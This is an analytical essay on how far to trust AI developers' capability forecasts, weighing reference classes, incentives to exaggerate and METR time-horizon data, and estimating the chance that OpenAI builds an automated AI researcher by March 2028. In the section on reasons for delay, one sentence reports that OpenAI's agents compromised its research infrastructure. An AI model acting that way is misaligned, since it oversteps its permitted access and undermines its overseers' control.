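A developer that defines its own success can make its record look better than it is. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google hadn't published the prompt, the code or the logs, and it hadn't explained what would have counted as human help. If Google had predicted this a year earlier, it could have announced a success that nobody else could check. A company that often meets targets it defines itself may still do badly on someone else's test.

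### The case that old records mislead

AI developers have better data than most of the forecasters in the old collections of predictions. The experts whom RAND surveyed in 1964 mostly gave opinions, while a developer can extrapolate from several years of measurements of computing power, test scores and task length. It can also test its own unreleased models.

Developers can also correct mistakes faster than weapon makers. Rail gun designers may have to build a new barrel after a failed test. A software company can change its product and send the new version to every user within days, so it has more chances to get the product right before a deadline.

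The strongest argument against applying the past record to AI is that AI may speed up its own development. None of the technologies in Albright's or Mullins's collections could take over the research that improved them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicted that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. The recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is consistent with the start of such a loop, though higher spending may explain much of it.

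Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a claim will come true after six more doublings. At a steady rate, the six doublings would take 24 months. If each took 10% less time than the one before, they would take about 19 months, and if each took 10% more, about 31. A record of technologies that couldn't improve themselves can't be used to estimate how likely the 19-month case is.

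These arguments support claims about capability much better than claims about adoption or effects. Even for capability, they justify adjusting a base rate but not ignoring it. Waymo and Tesla also had plenty of data, frequent software updates and knowledge of their own unreleased systems, and both fell years behind their plans.

### Lin's distinction between weapons and software

Lin separates *artifactual* technologies, which provide a physical ability such as range or destructive power, from *architectural* technologies, which organise things that already exist. Rail guns and hypersonic missiles are artifactual. The assembly line was architectural because it transformed industry by changing the order of work. The shipping container was also architectural, since it was a plain steel box that let ships, cranes and trucks handle the same cargo.

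A new generation of defence companies presents AI as the leading architectural technology. They invest their own money in products and promise to improve them every few weeks with software updates. If they are right, rail guns and airborne lasers, which had disappointing records, are a poor reference class for AI.

Lin finds the distinction useful but has reservations. Most weapons depend on both kinds of technology, since a drone with excellent software still needs a motor and a battery. The new companies' confidence comes more from their business model than from an established record. Software is easy to change in principle, but the armed forces must test and certify it and protect secrets, which takes time. These companies often cite Ukraine's success with cheap drones. Critics reply that this success also depended on Western intelligence, steady supplies and experienced operators.

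Lin therefore judges military AI case by case. The four successes he cites are software that detects fainter missile launches in satellite images, a receiver that identifies enemy radars for a fighter aircraft, a search tool for Pentagon policy documents, and a system that predicts mechanical failures across more than 3,000 aircraft. For three of the four, his source is a supplier or a defence agency, so these successes have little independent confirmation.

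One of his failures is an experimental program that learned to recognise missiles from images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, yet it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. Software for a robotic tank marked a tree with the same box it had just used for a person. In another test, a squad of marines got past a detection system by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding up a small tree and doing somersaults.

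Lin's sources for these failures date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about what current models can recognise. They are better evidence that an enemy will deliberately behave in ways the developers didn't expect, a problem that quick updates can't fully remove.

The successes were all in specific jobs within larger systems, so they give a reasonable basis for believing a claim that AI will improve maintenance or missile warning. They don't support broader claims like that of General James Rainey, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, who in 2024 compared the changes under way to the nuclear arms race and perhaps the Industrial Revolution.

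### AI as a normal technology

People have made such comparisons before. Widnall, for example, suggested that the airborne laser might rank with the atomic bomb. The best-known argument for comparing AI with earlier technologies is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they offer this as the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it.

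In a talk with the same title, Narayanan divides the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt to them. Each stage has its own delays, and a better model mainly shortens the first. If the stages took one, two, five and twelve years, making the first instantaneous would cut the total only from 20 years to 19.

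The evidence for the later delays is fairly good. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the costs are widely known. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. However, a small change to the product then removed one of the delays. AI as Normal Technology also reports that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

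AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked different questions, so both figures could be right. Neither measures how often doctors changed a decision because of a chatbot's answer.

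Figures for the whole population have a similar problem. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the hours more informative. AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The objection is fair when AI is used for a single important decision, but a claim that AI will replace much of the workforce implies that it will account for a large share of working hours.

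Another dispute is about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the essay's assumption that many fields will resemble self-driving cars, where developers needed years of road trials to collect data. Waymo, for example, did not discover that its cars would honk at one another all night until they had filled a parking lot. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so nothing prevents a future AI from learning with far less data. That may be true, but developers still have to work out how to build such an AI. The assumption is also much weaker in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without a real-world trial.

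The LessWrong forum post *ai is not normal technology* disputes the use of past technologies as a reference class for AI. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The logic is sound, because we would expect slow early adoption whether AI is normal or is about to improve itself rapidly, so slow adoption can't settle which is true.

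Narayanan and Kapoor's position is hard to test in the short run because they write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team published by Asterisk, describes the same dividing line. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time that AI automates AI research, and the world to change radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth.

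"AI as Normal Technology" gives a strong reason to use past records of adoption and effects to judge claims about jobs, hospitals or economic growth. It gives almost no reason to doubt claims about capabilities, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Their argument is also weak when applied to adoption inside AI companies, which face few rules about using their own tools. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80% in little over a year.

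### Inside knowledge and the incentive to exaggerate

AI developers benefit when people expect fast progress, because investors may pay more for shares and talented researchers may prefer the company that seems likely to win. Distorting forecasts for these reasons would be strategic misrepresentation, but a developer could make the same errors without lying. Lin describes how people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome news and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome news. People who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to found or join an AI company.

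Research on other industries suggests that sincere overconfidence is common. Lin cites a study by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, who found that overconfident chief executives overestimated the returns on their companies' investments. They identified these executives partly by whether they kept their own company's share options for too long. Executives who did so were risking their own money, so they probably believed what they were telling other people. The study didn't score dated predictions about AI. But along with the finding that overconfidence helps chief executives innovate, it suggests that an executive's confidence is a poor guide to dates and costs, even if that confidence helps the company eventually build the product.

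Fear of lawsuits does little to restrain executives in interviews. Tesla escaped liability for the dates Musk predicted by arguing that they were puffery. American law also protects many forecasts by listed companies that carry suitable warnings, but not those made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be careful in its share filing than Amodei has on a podcast.

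However, that care mainly guards against understating risks. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company failed to disclose, so its lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of. The warnings about catastrophic AI in Anthropic's filing describe possible events, so they should not be graded as predictions.

Some developers also warn the public and ask for regulation. This is some evidence against the view that they will say anything to raise money, since rules could delay their products and raise their costs. But a warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to threaten the world also advertises it. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, and asking for a law commits them to little unless a legislature passes it.

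These warnings are moderate evidence that the speakers are sincere, and much weaker evidence that their dates are right. A developer that held back a finished and profitable model because of its own forecast would give better evidence of sincerity, but it could still be wrong about the date.

A calculation shows how incentives can cancel out inside knowledge. Suppose outsiders think a product has a 30% chance of being ready within a year, and the company then announces that it will be. Assume the company would announce this 90% of the time if the product were on schedule.

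| How often the company would make the same announcement if the product were behind schedule | Chance that the product is on schedule, given the announcement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 30% |

In the last row, the announcement provides no information, however much the company knows, because the company would have made the same announcement either way. Nobody can measure these rates precisely, but an observer can check whether the company has ever publicly postponed a target before the deadline. A company that never has probably belongs near the bottom of the table.

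This adjustment applies only to an estimate made without considering the announcement. The 38% success rate for developers' recent capability claims already reflects their knowledge and incentives, because developers made every claim in that record. Raising the 38% for inside knowledge or lowering it for hype would count those factors twice, unless the person making the current claim knows more, or has more to gain, than developers usually do.

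### How much the reference class matters

Imagine that the head of an AI company says in December 2026 that by mid-2028 its agents will complete 80% of a published set of two-day software tasks without help. This is a capability claim with a clear test, an 18-month deadline and a measured trend behind it. It could belong to any of these classes:

| Reference class | Success rate | Main weakness as a comparison |
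|---|---|---|
| AI developers' recent capability claims | 3 of 8 (38%) | Very few cases |
| Only the claims about limited abilities | 3 of 3 | Even fewer cases, and two depend on generous grading |
| Technology forecasts up to ten years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 38–39% | Mostly other technologies |
| Long-range trend forecasts (Mullins) | 48%, or 37% without one NASA study | At least ten years ahead |
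| Computing and communication by 2000 (Albright) | About 80% | Broad developments over 33 years |
| Musk's dates for self-driving Teslas | 1 of 21, and only partly | One man repeating one belief |

The answers range from about 5% to 100%, so anyone who has already judged the claim can choose a class that justifies almost any conclusion. Averaging all six wouldn't help, because some measure whether a technology arrived at all and others measure whether it arrived on time.

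The claims about limited abilities are the closest match, but three successes don't show that such claims always come true. One solution is to start with the success rate for a larger class of predictions and treat it as a chosen number of cases. If the 38% from Fye and colleagues counts as ten cases, it contributes 3.8 successes. Adding the three claims gives 6.8 successes in 13 cases, or 52%. If the 38% counts as only four cases, the result is 65%. A strict grader would accept only one of the three claims, which lowers the result to 37% with ten cases or 36% with four.

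There is no correct weight, but a high one seems wise here because the claims were divided into limited and sweeping ones after the outcomes were known. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore between about one third and two thirds. Three cases are too few to support a figure as precise as 52%.

Records that measure different things can still be useful if we apply each to the step it measures. Albright's 80% is a rough guide to whether a computing technology arrives at all. Of the 236 events in Mullins's record that happened, 152 (64%) did so within the hit window. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 51%, which is close to the middle of the range. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both records cover much longer forecasts.

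If the executive had claimed instead that the agents would be better than any programmer at everything, the closest cases would be the five sweeping claims, all of which failed, and the same method would give an estimate of 17% to 25%. If the executive also claimed that most large firms would be using the agents for this work by mid-2028, that claim would need a separate, lower estimate, because firms can rely on the agents for this work only if the agents are able to do it.

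The remaining disagreement matters for some decisions but not others. A legislature that would prepare for a 20% chance of the original claim coming true should prepare whether the right figure is 36% or 65%. An investor who can expect to make money only if the chance is above 50% has good reason to keep arguing about the reference class.

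## A current claim judged step by step: an automated AI researcher by March 2028

At the start of December 2026, OpenAI had sixteen months left to meet its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This claim is easier to examine than most developer claims because it has a date and OpenAI publishes relevant measurements.

### What OpenAI said

Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the target in an October 2025 livestream. "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher," Altman said, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* gives the definition as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects".

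OpenAI's later descriptions are mostly more modest, though in March 2026 Pachocki still imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", according to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its staff. By September, OpenAI was aiming for a researcher that works "under human supervision". Fortune (2026) interpreted this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

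The October statement is a goal, and Altman wrote on X that OpenAI might totally fail to meet it. The June sentence begins with "Our internal belief", as a forecast might, but it uses the word "may", which makes it almost impossible to prove wrong. None of these versions includes a probability, so outsiders have to estimate the chance of success themselves.

The June version may already be close to true. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. A quarter is arguably a significant fraction, so if OpenAI's share is similar, OpenAI could claim to have met the June version more than a year early. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading supervised work is much less than delivering a large project alone.

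### A test that both sides could accept

A grader could write this criterion for the October version:

"In the first quarter of 2028, an outside evaluator draws 20 projects at random from those OpenAI's researchers plan to start. Each would take a skilled researcher about 167 hours (a working month). OpenAI's system receives a one-page description of each problem and chooses the experiments itself. People may spend up to four hours supervising each project. OpenAI meets its target if outside researchers judge at least ten results to be as good as a staff researcher's. The evaluator publishes the score and method by 30 June 2028."

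A sceptic should like the limit on help, the outside judges and the random draw, which stops OpenAI from choosing the easiest projects. The test would let OpenAI use an unreleased model, spend as much on computing as it liked and fail half the time. The system also wouldn't have to choose its own research questions, a concession based on OpenAI's September wording.

With only twenty projects, a system with a 40% success rate would still pass by luck about a quarter of the time, so more projects would be better if OpenAI could afford them. If OpenAI or a government halts the work for safety reasons, the grader should record both a miss and the length of the halt. People preparing for such a system need to know when it will exist, but a deliberate pause is weak evidence of OpenAI's technical judgement.

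### How far the systems have come

In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and measured a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* points out that METR cautions that measurements around 16 hours are noisy. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it was running out of tasks that the best models failed.

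This problem had already affected Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than the 3.4 a forecaster has to extrapolate to get from 16 hours to a working month.

The doubling time is uncertain too. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same.

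Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute ones, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. A trend that includes the easy range between two and 30 minutes could therefore exaggerate future progress. However, recent models have improved quickly beyond that range. By Lee's figures, the time horizon rose from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours, the horizon doubled about every five months.

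OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks give a much lower starting point. Naam estimates from those data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The task length for 50% success is probably a little over two hours, since agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October.

The same data give some evidence of how fast agents are improving. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. In October, their success rate was 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks. If it keeps falling by that much each time the length doubles, the length they could complete 23% of the time doubled about twice, or every three and a half months. Part of the gain may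 come from researchers delegating different tasks. Naam also finds that the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts imply. Both findings could be right if agents are getting better at hard tasks without becoming reliable on easy ones.

OpenAI also asked researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but it comes from agents helping people rather than doing research on their own.

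### Extrapolating to a month of work

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 167 hours to the current time horizon. The table uses doubling times of four months, which is close to recent estimates, and seven months, which is close to the average since 2019.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
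| METR's tasks, 50% success: 16 hours in March 2026 | 3.4 | May 2027 (14 months) | March 2028 (24 months) |
| METR's tasks, 80% success: 3.1 hours in March 2026 | 5.8 | February 2028 (23 months) | July 2029 (40 months) |
| OpenAI's tasks, 50% success: about 2.2 hours in October 2026 | 6.2 | November 2028 (25 months) | Mid-2030 (44 months) |
| OpenAI's tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 9.3 | November 2029 (37 months) | March 2032 (65 months) |

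The dates span almost five years. Three of the four dates calculated from METR's tasks meet the deadline, but none of the four from OpenAI's tasks do. The choice of tasks therefore matters at least as much as the doubling time. OpenAI's tasks are the better guide because they are the work the automated researcher is supposed to do. They may still be too easy, since researchers chose which ones to delegate, whereas the proposed test would draw projects at random.

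### Why a long task still isn't a researcher's job

Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR scores its tasks automatically, that few of them penalize mistakes, and that none involve working with other agents. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because agents also improved on OpenAI's real tasks in 2026. But Naam estimates a 33-fold gap between real tasks and forecasts based on METR's tests. That gap equals five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. He thinks it is widening, which would add more time.

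A month-long project contains many steps that depend on one another. If there are five such steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. It can try again when it notices a mistake, and in mathematics or programming a computer can often find the mistake. But in research, a badly designed experiment may produce a believable wrong answer. Marcus similarly objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a measure requiring only 50% success can't show reliability, and that real engineers may oversee projects that last months or years.

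Researchers also have to decide which questions to pursue. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to score. The staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote in August.

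Agents have struggled even when progress is easy to measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 of human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%, while $10,000 of human labour would buy about 4%. METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and companies have released stronger models since. But two of the speedrun's leading contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and a test made of solvable tasks leaves out most of that work.

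### Applying a delay

Another approach is to assume that OpenAI will fall behind as much as other ambitious timelines have. The target was 29 months away when OpenAI announced it. Events in the *AI 2027* story have happened at roughly 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. At that pace, 29 months of planned progress would take 39 to 45 months and end between January and July 2029. OpenAI says its research intern arrived on time. If the delay therefore applies only to the sixteen months left in December 2026, the work would end between September and December 2028.

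This discount is only illustrative. It comes from another group's predictions about 2025 and averages quantities as different as revenue and test scores. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's research plans slip at the same rate. The *AI 2027* group later raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, which would move the first calculation to between July 2028 and April 2029. Applying any pace below 100% makes every target late, so the result is not separate evidence that OpenAI will miss this one.

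### Reasons to expect it sooner

The best reason to expect an earlier date is the acceleration METR found during an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress.

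Well-informed people had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

OpenAI may be speeding up too. In November it published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2 and a further one in an unreleased model. Toby Ord, who studies AI trends, worries that the pattern may be a measurement artefact.

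A modest acceleration would be enough to meet the deadline. The time horizon on OpenAI's tasks would reach 167 hours in March 2028 if it started at 2.2 hours in October 2026, the next doubling took three and a half months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

Anthropic's evidence has weaknesses, however. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies, which it can't repeat. Staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, yet measured progress only doubled. Perhaps the staff exaggerated, or had not used the model for long enough to affect the scores, or limits such as computing power offset most of the gain.

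### Reasons to expect it later

OpenAI itself warns that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink. An automated researcher that proposes ten times as many experiments still needs chips to run them.

Safety problems could also slow the work. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its newest model, Astra, and within a week the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total barely changed. A longer restriction could still delay the one model good enough to meet the target. OpenAI has also backed Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

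In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's investigation, Zvi put the chance of an AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under". Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His milestone is harder to meet than the test above, which lets people choose the problems. But Zvi has long expected rapid progress, so his estimate is probably higher than a typical expert's.

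### A range of probabilities

Based on the developers' record, a starting estimate of the chance that a claim comes true is 17% to 25% for sweeping claims and one third to two thirds for limited ones. OpenAI's target falls between these two kinds of claim, because it covers most of an occupation but its test allows supervision and many failures.

A reasonable range for the probability of passing the test by the end of March 2028 is 15% to 60%. The low end assumes that OpenAI's own tasks are the right guide and that the time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months. Those assumptions always give a date after the deadline, and the 15% allows for measurement errors. The high end assumes that AI is already speeding up AI research, that OpenAI benefits as much as Anthropic does, and that no long pause occurs. Even then, there is a 40% chance that agents will handle long tasks but still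 be unable to judge which experiments are worth running. Giving the two sets of assumptions equal weight yields a probability of a little under 40%.

There is a much higher chance, perhaps 75%, that OpenAI will announce by March 2028 that it has met its target. The company can choose the definition, as it did for the intern, and the June wording is very easy to satisfy.

### What should change the estimate

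To complete half of 167-hour tasks by March 2028, OpenAI's agents would need to double their time horizon every 2.8 months from October 2026. On that schedule, they would complete half of one-day tasks by about March 2027 and half of one-week tasks by about October 2027.

| Observation before March 2028 | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents meet both of those dates without human help | Raise it above 60% |
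| They still fail most one-day tasks at the end of 2027 | Lower it below 10% |
| METR reports a time horizon of a month at 50% success on its own tasks | Raise it slightly, since a four-month doubling time already predicts this for about May 2027 |
| METR's staff find AI-designed tests useful | Raise it |
| Agents beat people on the NanoGPT speedrun at equal cost | Raise it slightly |
| Outside investigators find that OpenAI's progress has at least doubled in pace because of AI | Raise it |
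| Outside investigators find little acceleration at OpenAI | Lower it |
| High-level planning remains a minimal share of agents' work through 2027 | Lower it |
| OpenAI stops training its best models for several months | Lower it |
| OpenAI postpones the target or adopts an easier definition | Lower it for the test above |

Several of these observations would probably come at the same time, because a much better model would improve most of the measurements at once. They should therefore count partly as one piece of evidence. Results on multi-day tasks deserve the most weight, especially if an outsider chooses the tasks and judges the work.
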